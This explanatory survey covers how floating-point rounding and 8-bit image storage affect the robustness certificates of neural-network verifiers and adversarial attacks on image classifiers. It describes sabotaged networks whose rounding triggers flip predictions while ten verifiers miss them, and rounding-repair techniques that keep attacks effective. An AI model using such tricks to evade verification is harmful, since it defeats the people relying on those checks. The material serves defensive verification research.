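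A proof can account for rounding if it also bounds the rounding error. Let E be the largest difference between the computed margin m̂ and the exact margin m on any input within the budget. If m is above E everywhere, m̂ is positive everywhere. In the example E is 1, so an exact margin of 0.5 is too small to guarantee that m̂ is positive. For ordinary trained networks E is tiny, and an attacker can exploit it only by finding an input where the exact margin is almost zero.

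### Attacks with arbitrary floating-point inputs

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such inputs on networks that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened a test image by a precisely chosen factor at which the proof only just succeeded, and used the verifier to find the allowed input with the smallest margin. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 on the 0-to-1 scale to small patches of that input, and kept those that lowered the computed margin.

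They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five ways of running the network in PyTorch, and found a misclassified input in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method called Winograd, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, was the most vulnerable. It failed for 7 of the MNIST images and 25 of the CIFAR-10 images.

These counterexamples are arbitrary float32 arrays. The random changes are about 0.00005 of a grey level, and even the darkened starting image is not a stored image. The attack disproves the verifier's claim for the network as run, but it found no counterexample among stored images.

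*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) starts from unaltered test images and exploits rounding in the certifier's calculation. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact L2 distance from an image x to the nearest misclassified input is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. A program that computes this formula in floating point may get a slightly larger number and so certify too large a radius. The attack searches floating-point inputs near the edge of that radius.

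Jin and colleagues tested 45 linear classifiers, each trained to separate two MNIST digits. The attack worked on 44, for up to 23.24 per cent of the test images. But the program that measured the changes to the images also rounded its results, so some changes may have exceeded the certified radius. When they used an upper bound on the true size instead, the attack worked on 11 classifiers, for at most 0.16 per cent of the images. They also attacked a small ReLU network, measuring the changes in ordinary floating point. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified the network as robust at 15.83 per cent of the distances at which they had already found an adversarial example.

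The starting images here are stored images, but the misclassified inputs are again arbitrary floats. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 grey levels and the change measured 333.6087764918924. Errors of this size rarely matter for stored images, because the squared L2 distance between two of them is always a whole number. The square of this radius is about 111,294.8, so a stored image inside it can be at a squared distance of at most 111,294. An error in the 13th decimal place of the radius would not change that limit.

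Loose bounds also give some accidental protection against rounding errors. When Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on their MNIST images, it proved 29 of the 32 originals robust but none of the darkened versions, for which MIPVerify had made its false claims. This raises the question of whether a sufficiently cautious certifier can ignore rounding.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a robustness guarantee proved for exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs in floating point. The certifier uses the earlier test, m(x) > Lε, where L limits how fast the margin m can change. It calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of soundness, but the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray searched for counterexamples on three float32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stopped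 after finding 30 for each.

All of these counterexamples have L2 budgets of at most about 0.000002 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.0005 of a grey level. Two different stored images differ by at least one grey level, so none of the counterexamples can be a pair of stored images.

Murray then repeated the search with stored images only, using an attack that rounded to whole grey levels at every step. For every certified test image, the attack looked for a misclassified 8-bit image within the usual L2 budget (76.5 grey levels for MNIST). It found none on any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but the result makes sense because most images pass the test by a margin far larger than the rounding errors.

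### Networks altered to exploit rounding

The result changes when an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network almost unchanged, and it leaves L unchanged because a constant shift does not affect how fast a function changes. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. Summing many such large numbers in the output layer adds further error. Together these effects made the rounding error in the output about a million times larger.

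Murray altered the other two networks in the same way. All three lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still approved most of the images it had approved before. The search over stored images now succeeded:

| Network | Added bias | Certified test images with an 8-bit counterexample | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
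| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

Both images in each pair are stored images, so a certifier that checked only stored images but used exact arithmetic would be wrong here too. The counts are lower bounds because the search is incomplete.

*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a more drastic alteration that makes a network misclassify unmodified images. The altered MNIST network contains a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, much like the one-pixel example. The result is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, and the rest of the added circuit changes the predicted label or leaves it alone depending on this result. One version has a test accuracy of 98.11 per cent in float64 and 0.11 per cent in float32, while another is accurate in float32 and inaccurate in float64.

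The order of additions can serve as a trigger too. In float64, adding 512 ones and then 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ gives 512, but starting the sum with 2⁵³ gives 0, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. Software orders the additions for speed, and the order can depend on how many images it processes at once. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, one altered network was 0.11 per cent accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate when it classified them in batches of ten.

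The tests covered ten verifier configurations, including versions of MIPVerify and β-CROWN, each run on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten missed the precision trigger and the 512-ones trigger, although the 512-ones trigger did not fire in any of the eight environments tested. All ten detected the trigger that depended on batch size, because bounds computed in the usual order happened to include its effect.

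The misclassified inputs are ordinary test images and therefore stored images. These results matter more than the earlier ones to someone who counts only stored images, because the attacker does not need to change the input. But the results depend on deliberate sabotage of the network. Someone who trained the network has little reason to expect a neuron that adds and subtracts 2²⁴. Jia and Rinard raise the case of a user who downloads a network and relies on a verifier to decide whether to trust it, and that user has to consider the possibility.

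### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Supporters of real-arithmetic proofs can reply that rounding errors have known limits, so a proof can account for them. The verifier must round its own calculations in the safe direction, and the proof must also allow for rounding in the network's calculations.

The first part is fairly easy. Jin and colleagues replaced each number in the radius calculation with an interval, rounded the lower end down and the upper end up, and reported the lower end of the final interval as the radius. Their attacks on random linear classifiers then failed every time. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius is not a safe substitute, because the error depends on the data and the model. They built a linear classifier on which an attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1.

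For the network's own rounding, Murray's method compares the computed margin at the original image x with the computed margin at any other allowed input. It certifies x if, for every wrong class,

m̂(x) − Lε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₁ bounds it at every input within the budget. The exact margin at x is therefore at least m̂(x) − E₀. At any other allowed input, the exact margin is lower by at most Lε, and the computed margin is at most E₁ below the exact one. If the computed margin at x is 0.5, Lε is 0.3, E₀ is 0.02 and E₁ is 0.03, the computed margin at every allowed input is at least 0.15, so the proof succeeds.

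The limits E₀ and E₁ come from a layer-by-layer calculation. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly the most that its weights can stretch a vector, and it adds its own rounding errors. Apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 in the first layer and this factor is about 0.00018. In float16, where u is 2⁻¹¹, the factor is about 3.5, which is too large to be useful, and the method certified no images.

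The limit on a sum holds for any order of additions, so it also covers the reordering that *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits. The numbers in those triggers are so large that the limits would far exceed any normal margin, and the proof would correctly fail. Restricting the inputs to stored images would hardly reduce E₀ and E₁, because they depend on the weights and the size of the input, not on the spacing between inputs.

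Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the searches above. The table shows the tradeoff on ordinary networks, as the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the tool certifies. The last two columns give results for GPUPoly, an older tool based on linear relaxation that can also account for floating-point rounding.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
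|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The version with measurements also runs the network in float64 before deployment and uses the results to tighten the error limits. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters. At float64, neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding.

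The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, whereas the margin the proof must keep in reserve grows with the budget. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as large as its budget. The ratio is 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. GPUPoly loses more because it adds an error term to every product in its analysis, and these terms compound. Its float32 results are still somewhat better than they should be, because Murray's modified version of the tool leaves out some of the rounding.

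The two tools check different inputs. Murray uses L2 budgets, and GPUPoly checks a smaller L∞ box inside each L2 ball. For CIFAR-10, the box lets each pixel value change by at most 0.65 of a grey level, so the original is the only 8-bit image in it. The discrete guarantee therefore holds for every image the network labels correctly, which is 57.74 per cent of them all. The fall from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent is a loss only of proofs about inputs with fractional pixel values.

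Murray's certifier is limited more by the networks and hardware it covers than by its speed, since it takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its proof assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest value. Some processors combine several operations or use special methods such as Winograd convolution, and these need their own error analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying which implementations each sound verifier's results cover.

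Most leading verifiers do not check the executed arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT uses rounded intervals to account for rounding error in its own calculations.

### Quantised networks

Another solution is to change the network so that its arithmetic is easy to define exactly. A quantised network uses integers, for example 8-bit ones, in which some of the bits represent a fraction. After each weighted sum, it drops the digits that no longer fit. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the sum does not overflow, so the label does not depend on the processor or the batch size.

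Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can also produce exact results. If all values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

But a proof for the original real-valued network does not carry over to its quantised version, because quantisation usually rounds much more coarsely than float32. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that more bits do not always make a network more robust. Take their example of the value 5/16, or 0.3125, and suppose that the classifier is right whenever this value is above 0.3:

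| Fractional bits | Spacing | Rounded value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Right |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 | Right |
| Exact | none | 0.3125 | Right |

A proof that the exact network, or the version with one or three bits, is robust does not guarantee that the version with two bits is robust.

Giacobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained MNIST classifier with 890 neurons. They varied the precision inside the network but kept the input at 8 bits, so every attack they found is a valid 8-bit image. With L∞ budgets of one or two grey levels, they obtained results for all versions of the network on 244 test images. Some images were safe at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

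| Bits inside the network | Correct without an attack | Robust | Robust only in the real-valued network | Robust only in the quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25 per cent at 6 bits mostly reflects the network's poor accuracy. The 6-bit network mislabels 26.6 per cent of the images without an attack, and attacks make it mislabel only another 3.7 per cent. From 9 bits upward, the real-valued proof gave a wrong answer for fewer than one image in a hundred. Counterexamples transferred less well, as 20 per cent of the attacks found on the real-valued network did not fool the quantised one at 9 and 10 bits.

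Giacobbe and colleagues got the exact answer with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Their formula treats every number as a string of bits and describes the network's multiplications, shifts and cut-offs exactly. It is satisfied by any image within the budget that receives the wrong label. Such an image is an 8-bit counterexample for the network as executed. If the solver shows that none exists, the discrete guarantee holds for the executed arithmetic, and no error bound is needed.

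Checking this precisely is slow. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10. Even these times depended on splitting each long sum in the formula repeatedly into halves instead of adding one term after another, which works because integer sums can be regrouped freely. Without this splitting, the 6-bit network took 3 hours and 25 minutes per image, and the solver could not finish any of the larger ones within 16 hours.

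Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the search up to a thousand times as fast. Their program first computes an interval for every value in the network, then uses these intervals to rule out impossible cases, such as the inactive state of a neuron whose input is always positive. On a 6-bit MNIST network with a budget of one grey level, it settled all 99 images. With a budget of four, it settled 54 images, or 56 per cent, while the earlier method settled only one image using the same underlying solver.

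Interval bounds suit quantised networks well. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the ends of an interval gives valid bounds. In principle, people can therefore train quantised networks to keep these intervals narrow, as Gowal and colleagues did for real-valued networks. But a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training has to use an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding, while the final check uses the exact integer operations.

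Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than verifying real-valued ReLU networks, an NP-complete problem. However, their proof allows complicated conditions on the output and uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An ordinary robustness check of an 8-bit classifier involves neither. Finding an 8-bit counterexample may still take a very long time, but anyone can confirm one by running the network on the image.

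## Why rounding undoes small perturbations

A real-valued counterexample is almost as worrying as an 8-bit one if an attacker can easily convert it into an 8-bit image that still fools the classifier. In 2020, Bonnet and colleagues found that ordinary rounding undid most small attacks on standard ImageNet networks, but choosing more carefully whether to round each value up or down restored nearly all of them.

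### Large and small changes

The original image has integer pixel values, so rounding the attacked image is the same as rounding the changes. When the changes are several grey levels in size, their fractional parts can take any value, so the rounding error is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, with a mean square of 1/12. The error is also uncorrelated with the change, so rounding an attack of L2 size ρ gives an expected squared distance of ρ² + n/12 from the original image, where n is the number of channel values. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 channel values, so rounding adds about 22,350 to the squared distance. This increases an attack's L2 size from 5,000 to only about 5,002.

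This formula fails for small changes because most of them round to zero. Bonnet and colleagues modelled the attack's change as a vector of fixed length in a random direction and calculated how much of it remains after rounding. In a large image, each channel's change then follows a nearly normal distribution, which gives these values:

| Mean squared change before rounding | Typical change in grey levels | Channel values that stay changed | Mean squared change after rounding |
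|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Fewer than one in a million | Almost 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 7.7% | 0.077 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 1.083 |

Rounding shrinks attacks with a mean squared change below about 0.08 and enlarges those above it. For a 299 by 299 colour picture, this threshold equals an L2 distance of about 146 grey levels, or 0.57 on the 0-to-1 scale. The model is only a guide because it assumes that attacks point in random directions, and real attacks do not. An attack that concentrates its changes in a few pixels survives rounding better than expected from the table.

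Published attacks fall on both sides of the crossover. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* gives the average L2 size of Carlini and Wagner's attack on ordinary networks for three data sets. Converted to grey levels per channel value, these sizes are:

| Data set | Average L2 size, 0-to-1 scale | Typical change in grey levels | Mean squared change |
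|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 12.7 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.23 | 0.053 |

Rounding hardly alters the attack on MNIST. On ImageNet, the attack can spread its change over so many channel values that most of them move by less than half a grey level, and rounding returns those to their original values.

The fast gradient sign method is the extreme case because it changes every channel value by the same amount, ε. If ε is 0.49 grey levels, every change rounds to zero and the file is identical to the original. If ε is 0.51, every change rounds to a full grey level, which almost doubles the L2 distance. With simple rounding, an attacker therefore cannot use this method to produce anything between no change and a change of one full grey level everywhere.

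### Attacks that stop at the boundary

An attack can also fail after rounding because it barely succeeded before rounding. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a constant times a penalty. The penalty falls to zero as soon as the target class has the highest score, and after that, moving further from the original only increases the total. The search therefore ends just past the boundary, where the margin is only slightly negative.

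Carlini and Wagner also found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack that ends at the decision boundary therefore needs nearly all of its change. If rounding halved the change at every pixel, the label would return to the correct class.

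Rounding does little to weaken an attack that makes large changes, because the rounding errors point in random directions. Suppose the margin's gradient has an L2 length of G. An attacker who moves the image t grey levels along the gradient changes the margin by about tG. Each pixel's rounding error has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or about 0.29 grey levels, so random rounding errors typically change the margin by only 0.29G, and they are as likely to help the attack as to hurt it. An attacker can offset a typical loss with about 0.3 grey levels of extra L2 distance, spread over the whole image.

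Rounding errors systematically cancel small changes. When a change of 0.3 rounds to zero, the error is −0.3, which returns the pixel to its original value. Across thousands of pixels, these errors remove most of the attack's effect on the margin.

Attackers can allow for rounding by requiring a more negative margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, which they left at zero. A higher setting makes an adversarial image more likely to survive rounding, but it also increases the distance from the original, even for images that would have survived anyway.

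### Choosing between rounding up and rounding down

Bonnet and colleagues instead repair the image after the attack. Their method can be added to any attack, but it needs the network's gradient. For each channel value, it considers only the two nearest whole numbers, so a change of 0.3 can become 0 or 1, and a change of −1.6 can become −2 or −1. With n fractional values, this gives 2ⁿ possible images, too many to test.

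They score each image by its squared distance from the original and by a loss, which is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the wrong class that the attack favoured. A negative loss means that the classifier is wrong. Near the attack's output, they approximate the loss as linear, so each channel value contributes separately. Let u be the attack's change to one channel value and g the gradient of the loss there. The rule chooses the whole number e, either ⌊u⌋ (u rounded down) or ⌈u⌉ (u rounded up), that minimises

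e² + λge.

The first term favours staying close to the original, and the second favours a lower loss. The multiplier λ sets the balance between them. Comparing the two options gives the rule of rounding up if 1 − 2⌈u⌉ ≥ λg and down otherwise.

With λ = 0, the rule always picks the option closer to the original. As λ grows, more channel values switch to the option that lowers the loss. Each of these values switches when λ passes the ratio

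r = (1 − 2⌈u⌉)/g.

This ratio is the extra squared distance divided by the reduction in loss, so the channel values that add the least squared distance per unit of loss reduction switch first. About a quarter of the channel values never switch, because the option closer to the original also lowers the loss.

The program sorts the ratios and uses binary search to find the smallest λ that produces a misclassified image. It runs the real network at each step because the linear approximation was often inaccurate on the ordinary networks. The repair takes one gradient calculation and at most 18 runs of the network for an ImageNet picture.

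A three-pixel example shows the tradeoff. Suppose an attack changes the image (120, 80, 200) to (120.45, 79.55, 201.4), where the loss is −0.01. The gradients and ratios are:

| Pixel | Change u | Options | Gradient g | Extra squared distance | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0 or 1 | −0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | −0.45 | 0 or −1 | 0.08 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Third | 1.4 | 1 or 2 | −0.20 | 3 | 15 |

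Ordinary rounding gives (120, 80, 201). If the loss is exactly linear, it rises to 0.151 and the classifier is right again. Increasing λ gives these images:

| λ | Stored image | Squared distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | (120, 80, 201) | 1 | 0.151 |
| 10 to 12.5 | (121, 80, 201) | 2 | 0.051 |
| 12.5 to 15 | (121, 79, 201) | 3 | −0.029 |
| Above 15 | (121, 79, 202) | 6 | −0.229 |

The search stops at (121, 79, 201), the first image with a negative loss. The third pixel has the steepest gradient, but changing it by 2 instead of 1 raises its squared change from 1 to 4. Changing that pixel alone by 2 would also fool the classifier, but at a squared distance of 4 instead of 3.

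No rounding rule can always keep an adversarial image adversarial, because some networks, like the one in the one-pixel example, misclassify only at pixel values between grey levels. In a large image, the attacker has far more combinations of grey levels to choose from than in a single pixel.

### Tests on ImageNet

Bonnet and colleagues tested the rule on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the NIPS 2017 contest. They attacked two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 that had undergone *adversarial training*, or training on attacked images to make the network more robust. Without an attack, ResNet-18 labelled 84.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, the ordinary ResNet-50 92.7 per cent, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 69.1 per cent.

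The results are curves showing the share of successful attacks at each distance. Distance here is the root mean square change per channel value, so 0.5 means half a grey level.

| Network and attack | Unrounded | Rounded to the nearest integer | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fast gradient sign | Success rises gradually with distance | Almost no success until the change is one full grey level, then almost complete success | About as good as unrounded, and 10 percentage points better at a distance of 0.4 |
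| ResNet-18, three iterative attacks | High success at small distances | Most of the success at these distances disappears | Slightly worse than unrounded |
| ResNet-50, fast gradient sign | Needs more than one grey level for 90% success | Not plotted | Over 90% success at a distance of 0.5 |
| Robust ResNet-50, iterative attacks | Needs much larger distances | Not plotted | As good as unrounded or better |

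The repaired fast gradient sign attack can beat the unrounded one because the repair uses a second gradient, taken at the attacked image. The repair can also leave some channel values unchanged, whereas the original attack must change all of them by the same amount. Using the gradient without considering distance changed about half the channel values by a full grey level, even for images that needed less change.

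Without rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack was the best on ResNet-18, followed by projected gradient descent, the iterative sign attack and the one-step version. The repair kept this order but made the differences tiny. Some of the apparent advantage of refined attacks therefore comes from changes too small for an image file to store.

The repair had to choose the option farther from the original for only about 4 to 5 per cent of channel values on the ordinary networks, but for 14 to 17 per cent on the robust network.

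### Why rounding matters less against a robust network

An attack on the robust ResNet-50 has to change each channel value by several grey levels on average, so few changes round to zero. Bonnet and colleagues show four pictures that they attacked with projected gradient descent, chosen from the cases with the most visible changes:

| Picture | Ordinary network, rounded | Ordinary network, repaired | Robust network, rounded | Robust network, repaired |
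|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23, attack fails | 0.32, succeeds | 7.16, attack fails | 6.91, succeeds |
| Baseball | 0.31, attack fails | 0.51, succeeds | 9.84, attack fails | 9.68, succeeds |
| Zebra | 0.33, attack fails | 0.42, succeeds | 9.09, succeeds | 8.79, succeeds |
| School bus | 0.33, attack fails | 0.45, succeeds | 12.06, attack fails | 11.82, succeeds |

On the ordinary network, the repaired images are 27 to 65 per cent farther from the original than the rounded ones are. On the robust network, they are 2 to 3 per cent closer, so confining the attack to stored images does not force the attacker to use a larger perturbation.

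Yet ordinary rounding also undid three of the four attacks on the robust network. This is probably because these attacks search for the smallest change that works and so stop at the decision boundary, where even a random rounding error can restore the correct label. Four selected pictures are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an attack can fail after rounding even when a misclassified stored image lies slightly closer to the original.

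Therefore, if a verifier's fractional counterexample stops fooling the classifier after ordinary rounding, that is weak evidence that nearby 8-bit images are safe. Anyone who wants to know whether the counterexample matters in practice should first try to repair it by searching for nearby integer pixel values that still fool the classifier.

### Later versions of the rule

In another paper from 2020, Bonnet and colleagues report success rates for the repaired version of projected gradient descent, counting only images that the network labels correctly without an attack. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 97.2 per cent of these images, at an average L2 distance of 81 grey levels. For EfficientNet-b0, a newer network, the figures were 88.0 per cent and 88 grey levels, and for a more robust EfficientNet they were 71.8 per cent and 112 grey levels.

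They also increased the rule's options from two integers per channel value to four, and replaced squared distance with measures of how detectable each change is. With one of these measures, the two extra integers raised success on the ordinary EfficientNet only from 88.0 to 88.8 per cent, so the two nearest integers are usually enough to fool the classifier. The average distance rose from 93 to 105 grey levels. The choice of measure had a much larger effect on detection. One detector caught 93.3 per cent of the images made with the original rule, but only 44.2 per cent of those made with the least detectable two-integer version.

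Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, extended the method to JPEG files and added a way to control the L∞ distance. They conclude that their rounding adds no extra distortion. The JPEG versions also challenge defences that use compression to remove attacks.

Zhu and colleagues published a similar method, DMS, in 2024. Its first step uses only the sign of the gradient to choose between rounding up and down, much like Bonnet and colleagues' rule with a very large λ. If the attack still fails, a second step estimates which channel values matter most, then raises 20 per cent of them by one grey level and lowers 20 per cent by one. The table shows the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet pictures:

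| Network | Rounded to nearest | Rounded down | Gradient chooses | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.32% | 97.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.21% | 78.95% | 96.53% | 98.07% |
| VGG16 | 33.71% | 75.32% | 92.67% | 95.49% |

Rounding everything down works far better than rounding to the nearest integer, probably because it turns every small darkening into a full grey level. The stored image is then farther from the original, so these percentages compare attacks of different sizes. The second step of DMS limits values only to the range from black to white, so it can also push some past an L∞ budget.

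Zhu and colleagues tried six other attacks on these networks. Rounding to the nearest integer weakened these attacks much less, and they still succeeded on 85 to 99 per cent of the images. The researchers also tested stored images on networks other than the one used to make them. Attacks on a different network usually need larger changes, and DMS raised their success rate by only about one percentage point on average.

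### Searching neighbouring stored images

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner restored their rounded attacks with a greedy search that changes one channel value at a time. Each value can go up or down by one, so a 299 by 299 colour picture has up to 536,406 neighbouring images, and running the network on all of them before every move would be slow. Bonnet and colleagues can rank the channel values with a single gradient calculation, which estimates the effect of every move at once. But the greedy search can change a value more than once, so it can reach images that Bonnet and colleagues exclude by choosing between two integers for each value.

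### Rounding at every step

DDN, published in 2018, avoids the repair by rounding during the attack. Each step follows the gradient and then rescales the total change to a set L2 size, which is 5 per cent smaller than in the previous step if the previous image fooled the network and 5 per cent larger if it did not. DDN then clips the image to the valid range and rounds it to whole grey levels, so the next step starts from an image that 8-bit integers can represent.

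Each reduction is 5 per cent, a figure based on the spacing of the grey levels. A hundred reductions in a row take the size from 1 to about 1.5/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is small enough for the search to find an attack that, after rounding, changes a single channel value by one grey level, the smallest change a file can record.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the DDN paper reports these results against Inception v3:

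| Attack | Output | Success | Average L2 size, 0-to-1 scale | Time for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | Real-valued | 100% | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| DDN, 100 steps | Stored images | 99.6% | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | Stored images | 100% | 0.362 | 1.6 hours |

DDN's stored images were closer to the originals than the slower attack's real-valued results. Every stored image is also a valid real-valued solution, so the slower search must have missed better ones. On ImageNet, the quality of the search can matter more than the restriction to whole numbers.

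An L2 size of 0.362 is about 92 grey levels, so a stored image at that distance can differ from the original in at most 8,507 channel values, or 3.2 per cent of them. Rounding at every step therefore forces the attack to concentrate its changes on the channel values that matter most.

In their own tests, Bonnet and colleagues found that DDN, limited to 100 gradient calculations, did worse than projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack under the same limit, both followed by the team's repair. They blame the ordinary rounding at the end of each DDN step, which changes the L2 size that DDN has just set. In the random-direction model, rounding shrinks a planned size of 100 grey levels to about 51 and one of 105 to about 61, so an intended increase of 5 per cent becomes about 20 per cent.

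They therefore replaced DDN's rounding with their own rule, which chose λ at each step so that the perturbation still had its planned size after rounding. This needed no extra runs of the network. The new version did better than DDN run without rounding, with only the final image repaired, and both did better than the original. Rounding at every step therefore works best when it keeps the perturbation at its planned size.

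### Tests on current models

Most of these results concern networks that are now several years old, but recent tests on larger models address parts of the question. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) describes an attack that makes vision-language models write needlessly long answers. The attack remained about as effective against the model Flamingo when a standard defence reduced the number of possible pixel values in the images.

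*Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces pictures to a few levels per channel before a large vision model reads them. With 20 levels, about 13 grey levels apart, attacks still succeeded. With 6 levels, the defence weakened attacks without reliably stopping them. It worked best with 3 levels, where the model labelled all six example pictures correctly. Unlike ordinary rounding, the method passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, so small changes can survive in the average brightness of an area. But even its 20-level version is much coarser than an 8-bit file, so 8-bit storage alone is unlikely to stop attacks of similar strength.

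Storing images as 8-bit integers still erases some attacks on current models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, for example, lost 5.9 per cent of their results to rounding. In the stored images that did change, the largest change was usually close to the full budget of 8 grey levels. Even with a generous budget, though, a search that stops early can return a change too small to store. None of these three tests compares unrounded, rounded and repaired versions of the same attack, so the evidence that repair works so well still comes from the older image classifiers.

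## How often rounding changes the results of attacks and verifiers

Bonnet and colleagues tested a few attacks on three ImageNet networks. Bu and colleagues covered many more methods, including verifiers. They analysed 35 methods without running them, then ran 20 tools and counted how many reported counterexamples still fooled the classifier after conversion to stored images.

### The 35 methods

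The study covers 25 attacks and 10 verifiers. In the 2019 version, Bu and colleagues classify 34 of them as searching over real numbers, and five of these 34 as taking rounding into account:

- The fast gradient sign method can use steps that match the smallest bit of an image.
- DLV, a verifier, searches a grid chosen so that its counterexamples survive conversion.
- SafeCV, another verifier, sets each changed pixel to its lowest or highest value, which an image file can always store.
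- Carlini and Wagner's attack and the testing tool DeepConcolic convert their results before checking them.

That leaves 29 methods that rounding can affect. Two of them, JSMA and a version of the basic iterative method with momentum, let the user choose a step size in whole grey levels. Four others rely on existing attacks and inherit their behaviour. The remaining 23, including eight of the ten verifiers, have no setting that avoids the problem.

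The number of affected methods could be 28 or 29. The journal version also classifies a verifier called DSGMK as searching over integers, which would leave 28, but its abstract still gives 29.

### Attack results before and after conversion

For each tool, Bu and colleagues counted the real-valued counterexamples it found and how many still worked after conversion. The *gap* is the share that no longer worked. DeepXplore, for example, succeeded on 65 per cent of its inputs before conversion and 28 per cent afterwards, so its gap is (65 − 28)/65, or 57 per cent.

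| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| JSMA | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 98.61% | 98.58% | 0.03% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| DeepXplore | 65% | 28% | 57% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% | 88% |
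| ZOO | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% | 90% |

Rounding undid three of the fast gradient sign method's successes on 10,000 MNIST digits. The other attacks in the table ran on ImageNet networks, mostly with the same 100 photographs, all of which four standard networks label correctly. Of the 20 attacks and verifiers, 14 lost at least some of their successes to rounding, and eight of those lost more than half.

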